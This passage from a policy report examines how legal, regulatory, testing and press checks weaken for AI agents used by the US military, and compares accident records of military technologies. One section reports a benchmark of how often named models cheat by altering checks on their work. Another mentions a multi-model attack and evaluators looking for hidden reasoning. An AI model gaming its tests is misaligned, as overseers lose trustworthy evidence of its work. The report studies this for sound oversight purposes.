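Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do on a classified network, so someone else would have to notice if an officer broke the contract's restrictions. A company's agent faces several checks besides its developer's. The table compares these checks for two long-horizon agents, one run by a bank and one run by a US military command on a classified network.

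| Check | The bank's agent | The military command's agent | Effect on the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who can leave | The bank can change supplier, and its clients can change bank | The Pentagon can change supplier, but the people its agent harms can't leave | Weakens |
| Lawsuits | People it harms can sue the bank or the developer | Immunity blocks most suits against the government and some against the developer | Nearly disappears for the government, weakens for the developer |
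| Insurers | They ask questions, charge more or refuse cover | The government generally bears its own losses | Disappears |
| Regulators | Banking, privacy and AI authorities | The military's own directives | Replaced |
| Outside evaluators | They can test the same model or a close relative | They can test only the public version | Weakens |
| Press and researchers | Clients and staff can talk, and outsiders can try the product | Leaks, official statements and lawsuits over records | Weakens |
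| Legislators | General laws and public hearings | Committees that see secrets and control the budget | Replaced |
| Internal test offices | The bank decides what to test | The law requires independent tests of major systems | Replaced |

Military suppliers can still lose their customer, as Anthropic did over contract terms. But civilians harmed by military AI in a war zone can't take their business elsewhere, as a bank's clients soon would if its AI agent lost their money.

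Insurers are a useful check because they have to judge beforehand how likely an agent is to fail, but the US government mostly doesn't buy insurance. A developer may still buy liability cover, but its insurer can't inspect a classified network, and many commercial policies exclude losses from war.

Officials don't have to tell reporters much about military AI. DefenseScoop's *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead* describes a 2025 attempt to learn whether the Pentagon had vetted the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI before giving each company a contract. An official replied that the department was following "risk management practices" and declined to elaborate. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's first AI centre, said he used to discuss testing openly without revealing anything sensitive.

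### Regulators

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems marketed or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". A model sold to both banks and armies must still meet the Act's requirements because of the banks. If it is among the most powerful models, its developer must assess it for serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU. If only armies kept buying the model, it would probably fall outside the Act. Losing its civilian customers could therefore end both the developer's legal duty to report incidents and the commercial pressure to prevent them.

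The United States has no comparable federal law, but states can regulate military contractors on the same terms as other companies unless Congress says otherwise. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. The law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract, so a secrecy clause might override the duty to report.

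### Suits against the government

American soldiers generally can't sue their government when its negligence injures them. The Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 lets people sue the United States much as they would sue a private person. But in *Feres v. United States* (1950) the Supreme Court ruled out claims for injuries "incident to service", an exception that isn't in the Act. The rule affects about 1.33 million active-duty troops and 770,000 members of the National Guard and reserves, according to *The Feres Doctrine* (2026) by the Pacific Legal Foundation, an advocacy group critical of the rule.

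Courts apply the rule far from any battlefield. In 2021 a civilian government employee who was looking at her phone drove into Cameron Beck, an off-duty Air Force sergeant on his way home for lunch, and killed him. Lower courts dismissed his widow's suit, and the Supreme Court declined to hear it in *Beck v. United States* (2025). Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed that the 1950 decision behind the rule was hard to justify but wanted Congress to fix it. Congress has made only limited exceptions, including one for people exposed to contaminated water at a Marine base, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Feres Doctrine*. A service member's family that can't sue over a distracted driver is unlikely to be able to sue over an AI agent that sent a convoy down the wrong road.

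Foreign civilians have even less chance in court, because the Federal Tort Claims Act excludes claims that arise abroad or from combat in wartime. The US military sometimes makes voluntary payments to families, but the payments don't give families a right to see the evidence. Such rules help explain how a military can bear only part of the loss from a failure, as in this report's single-run model.

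### Suits against the developer

Developers have less protection than the government. In *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), a father sued a helicopter manufacturer after his son, a Marine pilot, drowned in a crash. He argued that the escape hatch was defective because it opened outwards, against the water pressure. The Supreme Court held that a manufacturer is immune if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the manufacturer warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not.

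In *Hencely v. Fluor Corp* (April 2026), the Supreme Court refused to extend that protection to contractors who break the military's rules. The case arose from a 2016 suicide bombing that killed five people and wounded 17 at an American base in Afghanistan. The bomber, a Taliban operative, worked for a Fluor subcontractor. An Army investigation found that Fluor had supervised him poorly, let him check out tools that he used to build the bomb, and failed to escort him around the base as the rules required. Winston Hencely, a soldier whom the blast permanently disabled, sued Fluor for negligence. The Court ruled 6–3 that federal law did not block his suit, because the government had neither ordered nor authorised the conduct he sued over.

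Suppose an agent sends a convoy down a closed road because it ignored a list of closures that the contract required it to obey. An injured soldier might be able to sue the developer under the *Hencely* ruling. If the agent took the road because the Pentagon had asked for a model that never questions an order, *Boyle* would probably protect the developer. Most failures would be harder to classify, because nobody writes precise specifications for everything a language model does. A developer that sold the military an ordinary commercial model would also struggle to argue that the government had chosen its design.

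*Hencely* gives developers a reason to follow their contracts closely, but they may not bear the cost of a lawsuit. The Pentagon can agree to cover a contractor's losses from unusually hazardous work. Congress could also overturn the ruling, and the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Says Negligence Suits Against Military Contractor* (2026) notes that Congress has already blocked suits against contractors over atomic weapons tests. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that such cases would require judges to examine the military's own decisions. That would be hard to avoid with AI, because a developer would surely point out that the Pentagon had tested and approved its model, just as the Army had screened the bomber and approved his employment despite knowing of his past involvement with the Taliban.

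### State secrets

The government can also keep military secrets out of court by invoking the state secrets privilege. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Secrets Privilege*, it has done so in two kinds of cases. If the subject of the lawsuit is itself a secret, the court must dismiss the suit. If the government withholds only particular evidence, the suit continues only if the parties can proceed without it.

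In a 1953 case, the Supreme Court allowed the government to withhold evidence, the Air Force's accident report on a military plane crash, from the widows of three civilians who had died in the crash. The report became public about half a century later. It described maintenance failures, and the families argued that it had never contained military secrets.

The Congressional Research Service notes that the government has often used the state secrets privilege in suits against contractors. In 2011 the Supreme Court held that the privilege could leave the Pentagon and a contractor with no way to enforce their contract in court. A judge might therefore be unable to settle a dispute between a developer and the military over whether a classified agent had met its specification. The privilege could also undermine *Hencely*, because an injured soldier has to show what the military told the contractor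 to do, and those instructions may be classified.

### Reviews within government

A 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions requires the countries that joined it to check that new weapons are lawful. The United States never joined, but its own policy requires similar reviews. These reviews cover only weapons, so an AI agent that plans supply routes or summarises intelligence would not need one, even if its mistakes could kill people.

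The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 sets extra rules for autonomous weapons. Under the January 2023 version, senior officials must approve most weapons that select and attack targets without further human action, once before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in an emergency. The directive exempts cyber capabilities, although a military seems most likely to keep a long-horizon agent for computer network operations. It also would not apply to Agent Network, which does not attack anything itself.

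Inspectors general and GAO can read classified records, which journalists and civilian researchers cannot legally do without permission. But the defence secretary can stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing sensitive operations or intelligence, as long as the secretary tells Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025, and their successors may be more cautious.

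Congressional committees have more power over the Pentagon than most regulators have over a company. They can demand classified briefings and refuse to fund a programme. But the Pentagon can fail to report for some time before Congress responds, as shown by the overdue reports that led the Senate committee to propose limiting the autonomous warfare group's funds. Committees have few technical staff, so they rely heavily on auditors and testers to find problems.

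### What the auditors found

GAO reported in 2023 that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI, though it already had hundreds of AI projects. In 2020 the inspector general found that military organisations and contractors working on AI had not consistently applied basic security controls to protect their data. Both audits predate the Pentagon's frontier AI contracts, so they are better evidence of how the department handles new technology than of how safe its current models are.

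The later audits of prototype agreements and the Army's headset, described in earlier sections, cover procurement more broadly. Testers of an AI agent could easily repeat the headset programme's mistake by measuring the agent's error rate without first agreeing how many errors are too many.

Congress created the Pentagon's operational testing office in 1983 to judge independently whether weapons work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff from 94 to about 45 and ended its use of support contractors. He said this would remove redundant work and save more than $300 million a year. Khlaaf told DefenseScoop that the cut signalled a push to adopt AI faster "without the rigorous processes that have existed since the 1980s".

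The armed services run most of the tests and the office mainly oversees them, so the cut does not mean that the Pentagon does half as much testing. But it came just before the four frontier AI contracts and left fewer independent people to question the results. Khlaaf also thought the Pentagon had awarded those contracts too quickly for proper testing beforehand. The Pentagon replied that it would assess risks during the prototype work, which is reasonable if the prototypes stay away from real operations. Khlaaf doubted that even such experiments were safe, because outsiders can sometimes study a model's answers to extract the secret data used to adapt it.

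### The rules for buying AI software

*Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether the Pentagon's rules tell officials how to buy AI safely. It focuses on the Software Acquisition Pathway, the main process for buying custom military software. The pathway has a planning phase, in which officials write strategies for testing, security and support, and an execution phase, in which developers release the software in repeated small updates.

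Lugo and Davis took two invented programmes through the planning phase. The first was an AI system that combined images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets, which a human would approve or reject. The second was conventional software that planned fuel-efficient flights. For each programme, they rated the guidance on five concerns as "Explicit" if it gave officials direct instructions, "Partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "Absent" if it gave no useful help. These were the ratings for the targeting system.

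| Concern | Rating | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Partial | No minimum standards for recording where training data came from or how well people labelled it |
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI is in supplementary documents that officials may overlook |
| Security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, model and settings |
| Maintenance | Partial | No clear point at which worse performance requires retraining or new approval |
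| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan or checkpoint to confirm that people can override the system |

The same rules worked reasonably well for the flight planner because its calculations are predictable, so a person can check a route against known fuel, weight and weather figures. But the targeting system's supervisor has to judge uncertain recommendations under time pressure and recognise when conditions have changed too much to trust them. The Pentagon has published principles on human responsibility for AI, but Lugo and Davis found no fixed step in the process where someone must check that the system follows those principles.

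Poor traceability would also make accidents harder to investigate. If the system recommended the wrong building, investigators might be unable to tell whether the cause was a software attack, corrupted training data or a fault in a model bought from another company. Officials might also treat a new version of the model as a routine software update and skip the tests that would reveal a change in its behaviour.

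Lugo and Davis recommend a separate track for AI within the existing process, with required documents and checkpoints. This seems sensible, but extra paperwork helps only if someone has the skill and authority to reject a bad plan.

The ratings are one analyst's judgments, because only one of the two researchers had direct experience of defence procurement. The study covers planning documents as of late 2025, not real programmes, and its conclusions may apply less well to office tools such as GenAI.mil. Some officials probably do better than the rules require. The maintenance rating may be too generous, because it relies partly on a White House memo that excludes AI bought for national security systems. That exclusion would probably cover a real targeting programme.

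### Testing agents in command and control

In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) asked whether existing tests can show that a military agent is safe to use. They collected 240 testing practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and interviewed about a dozen specialists. They identified eight assumptions behind these practices and considered whether each would hold for agents.

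All eight assumptions looked weaker. For example, testers usually assume that they know which data sources and tools a system will use, but an agent can choose its sources while it works. They also assume that a system stays the same until someone changes it. But an agent that keeps notes on past work may behave differently next month even if nobody has updated its software, so its test results can go out of date without anything prompting a new test.

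Persistent memory also affects how many tests are enough. If an agent completes 300 independent runs without a failure, testers can be about 95% confident that its failure rate is below 1%. That calculation assumes every run tests the same agent under comparable conditions. If the agent learns from each run, or if an early mistake affects several later ones, the 300 runs are much weaker evidence.

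In one of the study's invented scenarios, an agent that reassigns military units proposes moving a maintenance unit between support areas. Then, an hour before an attack, it proposes moving the unit that protects the main force. A conventional test might treat these actions as equivalent because both are unit transfers, and check only one. But the second could leave the main force exposed when it is most vulnerable.

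Groups of agents create further problems. Separate agents might produce supply, strike and intelligence plans that are each sound but assume the troops are in three different places, and testing any one agent alone would not reveal the conflict. Richard and colleagues also cite an experiment in which attackers obtained unsafe results 43% of the time by combining two models, each of which complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. That experiment did not involve a military system, but it shows why testing the safety of two models separately is weak evidence of how safe they are together.

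The study mainly concludes that a programme can pass all its tests without showing that the agent will behave safely in use. Narrower claims are easier to support. Testers could approve an agent for one defined job, examine every step it takes as well as its final answer, and put software between the agent and its tools to block forbidden actions. They could also keep an unchanged copy of the approved agent and regularly give both versions the same tasks to see whether the working version has drifted.

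These findings conflict less with the "Explicit" rating for testing than they seem to, because the two assessments covered different things. Lugo and Davis assessed whether officials could find instructions for testing a system that recommends targets, while Richard and colleagues assessed whether tests of a more independent system would justify confidence in it. Officials could follow clear instructions and still learn too little about a long-horizon agent to be confident in it.

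The second study relies on public documents, so it may miss good methods in classified programmes. The researchers ran no experiments, chose interviewees through personal contacts and took many of their proposed solutions from civilian research that nobody has tried in military command. They also left the quality of human supervision for later work, which is a large gap because the Pentagon promises both rigorous testing and human oversight of its agents. If a commander approves nearly every recommendation, the agent may be very reliable or the commander may have stopped checking it, and the approval rate alone doesn't show which is true.

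### How often different models cheat

The choice of model also affects how much oversight an agent needs. In December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. An agent might cheat by altering the check on its work instead of doing the work. The last column of the table estimates the chance that a model would cheat at least once in ten runs, assuming the runs are independent and the rate stays the same.

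| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating | Chance of cheating in ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% | 8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% | 57% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% | More than 99% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% | More than 99% |

The Pentagon offers versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok on GenAI.mil but has been removing Claude. In this test, the Claude model cheated in about one run in 25, while a model from one of the suppliers the Pentagon is keeping cheated in about half. The military versions may behave differently, and Gray Swan's scenarios are not a sample of military work. The gap between Google's two models also shows that testers need to approve each model, rather than just its supplier, and test any replacement.

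A bank could read these results and choose another model or ask the developer to explain them, while an officer on a classified network usually has to use whatever the department has installed. If companies stopped using long-horizon agents, Gray Swan would have less reason to test them, and the Pentagon would lose a free warning about which ones cheat.

### Evaluators inside the developers

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given six METR staff access similar to its own employees'. It compared these staff to the examiners regulators place inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026), OpenAI described similar arrangements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes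 independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

These evaluators probably can't see how the military uses the models on classified networks. Employee-like access at Anthropic would not be enough, because the company's employees can't see the military's prompts. OpenAI's engineers may see more when they work with military units, but an evaluator would need a security clearance and the Pentagon's permission to join them. Even then, secrecy law would limit what the evaluator could publish.

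Embedded evaluators can still examine a model before the developer delivers it. They might discover that it cheats, hides its reasoning or becomes more dangerous when trained to refuse less often. But they would not see the model's military work, whereas a bank examiner sees a bank's actual loans as well as its rules. The evaluators would also have little reason to stay if the developer stopped improving the model for civilian customers.

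In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed problems in their own evaluations of cyber capabilities, as Richard and colleagues note. Outside evaluators could help find such problems before the Pentagon relies on the results.

### The Banks-Gillibrand bill

In October 2026 Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, proposed new reporting duties for the Pentagon's large AI suppliers. Vincent (2026) reports in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* that the bill would apply to companies with AI deals worth at least $100 million, subject to some further conditions. The defense secretary would have 180 days to write the detailed rules.

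Suppliers would have to tell the Pentagon about their security measures, who has access to their model weights, attempts to evade safeguards, and any worrying behaviour by their models, including unrequested actions. They would have to report national security incidents, such as the theft of a model, within 72 hours of discovery, and serious vulnerabilities or worrying behaviour within seven days of finding that the problem was material. At least every 90 days, they would have to certify that their information was still accurate and complete.

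The Pentagon would learn more about its suppliers without necessarily telling them more about itself. A developer can't report a failure on a classified network that it can't see. The seven-day deadline also wouldn't guarantee a prompt report, because a company could take weeks to decide that a problem was material. Requiring military users to report failures back to the developer would fill a larger gap.

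Whether a contract meets the $100 million reporting threshold could depend on whether the rules count its ceiling or the money first committed. OpenAI's 2025 contract would meet the threshold by its ceiling but fall far short by the money first committed. A small company with a $50 million contract to maintain an agent that civilian markets had given up would not have to report under either measure, though the agent might have no civilian users left to notice faults.

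### Other legislation

The 2027 defence authorisation act, which sets military policy for the year, could make some of these measures law, but it was still unfinished in early November. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported that banks and utilities wanted Congress to use the act to renew legal protections for companies that share information about cyberattacks. Those protections have been temporarily extended until 11 December. If they lapse, companies may share less about attacks by AI agents, including some the military would want to know about.

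The previous year's act required the Pentagon to set up a team to develop common methods for assessing AI models. These methods could fix the problem of scattered guidance, but only if the team is independent enough to report bad results.

A separate bipartisan bill would create a board to review cyber and AI incidents, DiMolfetta reported in November (*Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board*, 2026). Legislators were also proposing safeguards for AI agents in federal agencies. A review board could help the military learn from civilian accidents. Its members would need access to classified evidence to investigate military accidents, and the public would need some account of their findings.

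### How far this applies elsewhere

The immunities described here are American. In 2013 Britain's Supreme Court allowed soldiers and their families to pursue claims that the Ministry of Defence had failed to provide suitable equipment, so a British family might get further than an American one with a suit over a faulty AI agent. The EU's military exclusion leaves the regulation of military AI to each member state, whose laws on secrecy and claims against the armed forces differ. In China, neither courts nor journalists can independently examine the military, so outsiders know much less about how it tests AI.

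The technical findings should apply more readily to other countries. An agent whose memory changes its behaviour is hard to test anywhere, and many European forces buy or adapt the same commercial models. A smaller military may also lack its own testing office and depend on an ally's results, even if it uses the agent for different work.

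## Accident records of hazardous technologies in military hands

If insurers, most courts and most journalists can't check a military's AI agents, the agents' safety depends mainly on the military. Armed forces have managed other dangerous machines with little outside scrutiny for decades, and their records range from excellent to terrible. Ship reactors are the only machines discussed here that outlasted a civilian version, after nuclear cargo ships failed to compete with oil-fired ones. The others show how armed forces handle hazards in general.

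### The US Navy's reactors

Naval Reactors (2025), the office that runs the US Navy's nuclear programme, reports that by the end of 2024 the programme had accumulated more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation and its ships had travelled over 177 million miles. The Navy has never reported a reactor accident. Outsiders largely have to take its word for this, because most of the engineering is secret.

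This record is good evidence that a secretive military programme can be about as safe as a civilian industry, but it doesn't prove that the Navy is safer than civilian operators. The world's nuclear power stations have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years and lost five reactors to severe accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate the Navy would have had about two accidents on average, and a 15% chance of none. Naval reactors are also much smaller than those in power stations.

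Naval reactor parts have to meet stricter standards than civilian ones. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* gives several reasons, including the shock of battle and how close the crew is to the reactor. Admiral Hyman Rickover led the programme from 1949 to 1982, and directors now serve eight-year terms. Even this programme is not purely military, because its director answers to the civilian Energy Department as well as to the Navy.

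### SUBSAFE

The submarine USS *Thresher* sank in April 1963 with 129 people aboard, probably after a pipe joint burst and let in seawater. Shipyard workers had earlier tested 145 of its roughly 3,000 brazed joints with ultrasound and found 14% below standard. At that rate, more than 400 of the joints would have been substandard. The Navy sent the submarine back to sea without testing the remaining joints.

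Within months the Navy set up SUBSAFE, a programme to certify the parts of a submarine that keep water out and let it surface in an emergency. According to NAVSEA, the Navy's ship-engineering command, certification covers design, materials, construction and testing, and the Navy keeps the records for the submarine's whole life. The manager responsible for delivering a submarine on time can't waive a requirement unless engineers outside the manager's control agree, and a separate office audits the work.

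The US Navy lost 16 submarines outside combat between 1915 and 1963, or one every three years, according to testimony reproduced by SpaceRef. Since then it has lost one at sea, USS *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not been certified under SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety programme. This comparison overstates the programme's effect, because many of the early losses involved primitive submarines. A fairer baseline is the 18 years before SUBSAFE, when the Navy lost three submarines. At that rate, it would have lost about ten more by now.

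Cox (2018), the Navy's chief historian, cautions in *U.S. Navy Non-Combat Submarine Losses and Major Accidents* that totals of submarine losses depend on how a loss is defined. In 2012, for example, a shipyard worker started a fire that damaged USS *Miami* so badly that the Navy scrapped it. SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine safety program, does not cover such fires, and its success is limited to the hazards it was set up to control.

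### Army and Soviet reactors

The US Army also ran reactors, with a worse result. SL-1, a small experimental reactor in Idaho, was a prototype for powering remote radar stations. On 3 January 1961 one of its three operators lifted the central control rod by hand about 20 inches, when the maintenance job required about four. The reactor's power surged within a fraction of a second, and the resulting steam explosion killed all three men. Nobody knows why the operator lifted the rod so far.

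The reactor's design allowed a single control rod to start a runaway reaction. Control rods had also been sticking for months, and the boron strips that helped restrain the reaction had been deteriorating. Responsibility was divided: the Atomic Energy Commission owned the reactor, a contractor managed it, and military crews operated it. No engineer was supervising on the night of the accident.

The Soviet Navy had several fatal reactor accidents. In 1961 a reactor on the submarine K-19 lost cooling at sea. The submarine had no backup cooling system because the navy had rushed it into service to catch up with the United States. The crew improvised one, and eight of them died of radiation exposure within weeks. A reactor accident on K-27 killed nine in 1968, and an explosion while workers were refuelling K-431 killed ten in 1985. The Soviet government kept K-19's accident secret for almost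 three decades, so other crews and the public had little chance to learn from it.

### The V-22 Osprey

The Marine Corps, Air Force and Navy all use the Osprey, which takes off like a helicopter and flies like an aeroplane. Twenty service members have died in four Osprey crashes since 2022. In *Osprey Aircraft*, Moldafsky (2026) gave Congress GAO's figures for serious accidents, which involve death, severe injury or at least $600,000 of damage. The Marine Corps averaged 8.6 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal years 2015 to 2022 and 13.9 in the next two years. The Air Force's rate rose from 50.6 to 88.7, while the Navy's version had no serious accidents. These rates are uncertain because there were only 18 accidents in the later two years and the Air Force has just 52 Ospreys.

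In *Putting the Osprey in the Dock*, the defence analyst Robbin Laird (2025) says he thinks GAO has treated the aircraft unfairly. He places its long-run accident record near the middle for US military aircraft and blames rising accident rates across many fleets on poor funding, training and maintenance. A mid-range record is plausible for the Marine Corps Osprey, which was usually among the ten worst of 21 aircraft, but harder to believe for the Air Force version, which had the highest accident rate of 37 aircraft types in five of nine years.

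The V-22 Osprey programme left known faults unfixed for years, which even an average accident rate would not excuse. One fault makes the clutch between the engine and the rotor gearbox slip and then grip again, sending a damaging jolt through the drive system. This fault killed five Marines in 2022. The programme had first seen it in 2010 but took no effective action until 2023, according to a Navy review described by the aviation publication The Air Current.

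Impurities in the gear steel cause another. The Air Current also reported that the manufacturer and the Navy had known of these impurities since 2011, and that a gear first failed in flight because of them in 2013. They probably caused the 2023 crash off Japan that killed eight. A later assessment estimated that cleaner steel would reduce the risk by 85% but still leave at least one catastrophic failure per million flight hours. This implies an expected rate of at least 6.7 per million for the older gears.

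Defense One's *New GAO, Navy reports warn of serious V-22 Osprey safety risks* (2025) reports that seven of the Osprey's 12 worst accidents in four years involved part failures the programme already knew about. Reviews in 2001, 2009 and 2017 had recommended changes, but nobody had a way to track whether the changes were made. GAO found 28 unresolved risks with a median age of about nine years.

Investigators of the 2023 crash found that the programme office had not told crews about its earlier findings on gearbox risks. A Marine officer told GAO that crews relied on "underground" information sharing with other services, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy and GAO Reports Fault Material Issues, Poor Coordination Between Services* (2025). The Navy also found more than 40 safety-critical parts that crews had kept using past their approved lifetimes.

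NAVAIR (2025), the Navy's aviation command, says the Osprey is airworthy under current controls and is carrying out 32 recommendations from its own review. All five recommendations in GAO's *Osprey Aircraft* (2025) were still open in July 2026.

### Patriot's attacks on friendly aircraft

Patriot is a largely automated system for shooting down missiles and aircraft. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American crews fired at 11 targets. Nine were enemy missiles, which they engaged successfully. The other two were aircraft, one British and one American, and three airmen died, according to the Army Research Laboratory study *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007).

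Patriot shot down about one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 friendly sorties, of which there were roughly 41,000. Yet 18% of its targets were friendly, because enemy targets were so rare. An AI agent that scans huge amounts of data for a few threats would have the same problem. Many of its alarms could be false even if it classified almost everything correctly.

The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had already performed badly in training exercises. The Defense Science Board (2005) was "puzzled" that there had never been enough support to fix the problem properly. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot could mistake an aircraft for a missile, but Hawley found that the crews' training never included this. Their culture emphasised "trusting the system without question". Such trust made more sense against a mass missile attack, when crews would have little time to think,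 than when many friendly aircraft were in the air.

| Hazard | Earlier warning | Deaths | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Thresher*'s pipe joints | Failed tests during shipyard work | 129 in 1963 | SUBSAFE within months |
| SL-1's control rods | Sticking for months | 3 in 1961 | None before the accident |
| Osprey's clutch | 2010 | 5 in 2022 | Limit on the part's lifetime in 2023, new design in testing |
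| Osprey's gear steel | 2011 | 8 in 2023 | Better gears from 2026, full fix by 2034 |
| Patriot's identification errors | Exercises and tests before the war | 3 in 2003 | Software and training changes after the war |

### Two theories of accidents

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that some systems will eventually fail however well people run them. Such systems are complex, meaning their parts interact in ways nobody foresees, and tightly coupled, meaning one failure quickly causes the next. An organisation running one needs central control, because tight coupling leaves no time to improvise, but it also needs local control, because the system is so complex that only people close to a problem can understand it. Perrow thought no organisation could fully provide both.

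Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, were more hopeful. They studied what they called high-reliability organisations, including aircraft carriers, where crews handle jets, fuel and explosives on a crowded deck with few serious accidents. They credited constant training, careful study of mistakes, and a willingness to let the most knowledgeable person take charge in an emergency, regardless of rank.

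The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories on American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found many near misses, although the weapons had never detonated by accident, a record that seemed to favour the optimists. In 1979, for instance, training data in the missile-warning computers produced a false report of a major Soviet attack. Sagan also found evidence that secrecy and fear of blame had kept the military from learning from the near misses.

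The Navy's reactor record can't settle whether good organisation prevents serious accidents. An optimist can credit the organisation for the record, while Perrow could reply that 7,600 reactor-years are too few to reveal rare ones. Records of near misses would be more informative, but the most useful ones are secret.

Perrow's theory explains one Patriot shootdown well. Several radars close together tracked the same aircraft and produced a false missile track, an interaction that would have been hard to predict. The theory explains the failure of the Osprey's gears less well, because engineers knew that the steel could crack and the failure was avoidable. Most of the deaths in the table followed warnings that someone could have acted on, so the Berkeley group's advice is useful even if Perrow is right about the rarest accidents.

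### Software decisions made years earlier

Both theories concentrate on the people operating a system. In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) examines an earlier stage, when the military buys its software. Ding argues that accidents become more likely when developers settle the requirements first and let users try the product only near the end, when changing a bad design is slow and expensive. Ding cites a study of military aviation accidents that attributed 70–90% of safety-related decisions to the initial concept stage.

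In 1988 the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. The crew thought the aircraft was descending towards them when it was climbing. Their display showed its altitude but not whether it was rising or falling, so they had to work this out by comparing readings during what they believed was an attack. An engineer with combat experience had argued for such an indicator in the 1970s but lost the argument.

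In 1991, a Patriot battery failed to stop an Iraqi missile that killed 28 American soldiers. It failed because of a timing error that grew the longer its computer ran. Specialists had already written a fix but did not treat it as urgent, because they assumed that no crew would run the computer that long without restarting it.

The Air Force had better results with Kessel Run, its own software team, which worked closely with users. The 2021 evacuation of Kabul involved far more flights than the team's flight-planning software could normally handle, and the team fixed the problem within 12 hours.

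Ding's explanation is convincing for these cases, but they are few and all American. They do not show how many systems bought in similar ways were safe, and the Kabul operation lasted only 17 days. SUBSAFE has strict written requirements of the kind Ding distrusts for software, though Ding accepts that they can suit hardware, whose failures are easier to predict.

Frontier AI developers get feedback from millions of users and release new versions often, which is close to what Ding recommends. But most of those users are civilians, so if they stopped using frontier AI, developers could be left with the kind of weak feedback that Ding blames for past accidents.

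### What separates the good records from the bad

Five conditions could plausibly explain the difference: an authority that can stop operations, leaders who stay for years, open reporting inside the organisation, a design that changes slowly, and technical reviewers who are independent of those under pressure to meet deadlines.

| Programme | Authority to stop | Long tenure | Open internal reporting | Slowly changing design | Independent review |
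|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US naval reactors | Yes | Yes | Yes, by reputation | Yes | Yes |
| SUBSAFE | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes, with power to block |
| SL-1 | Divided | Unclear | Weak | No, experimental | Weak |
| Soviet naval reactors | Rarely used | Unclear | No | No | Weak |
| Osprey | Used after crashes | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes, but not followed up |
| Patriot | Unclear | Unclear | Weak | No, many upgrades | Yes, but not acted on |

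The evidence is strongest for open reporting and for reviewers who can force a change. The Osprey was reviewed many times, but nobody had to act on the findings. A slowly changing design is not enough, because known faults can stay in it. The Osprey has had no major upgrade since it entered service in 2007, and its known faults remained. Long tenure may have helped the naval reactor programme, but no other case here tests it. These judgments are also made in hindsight, and fatal accidents attract investigators who look for poor management.

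### The AI Acceleration Strategy

The Pentagon's AI policy favours speed. In a memo issued on 9 January, Defense Secretary Hegseth wrote under the heading "Speed Wins" that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (Department of War, 2026). The memo does not define alignment, which in AI research means how well a model's behaviour matches what people intend.

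Besides the race with rivals, Hegseth gave two main reasons. The first was that commercial models improve so quickly that old ones soon become inferior, and the memo describes newer models as "more robust" as well as smarter. The second was that soldiers learn more from using a tool in the field than from years of planning. Ding's work gives the second reason some support, though Ding wants early feedback from users, not simply faster deployment.

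FPRI's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* (2026) similarly suggests that the United States could overtake China by learning and replacing failed tools faster, though it also warns that the plan could fail. Supporters of acceleration in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy* argued that technological inferiority was the most dangerous risk. A Pentagon official said in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* (2026) that AI had helped an Army corps write a set of operations orders in about six weeks, a job that normally takes nine to 12 months.

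Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* objects that the policy measures success by the speed of adoption and ignores reliability. The objection is slightly unfair, because Hegseth's memo also orders measures of "mission impact", but it calls for no measure of errors or accidents. Sullivan points out that the memo threatens the budgets of exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI, which gives officers a reason to use a tool they distrust. In War on the Rocks, two former directors of the Pentagon's operational testing office warned against fielding software without rigorous tests.

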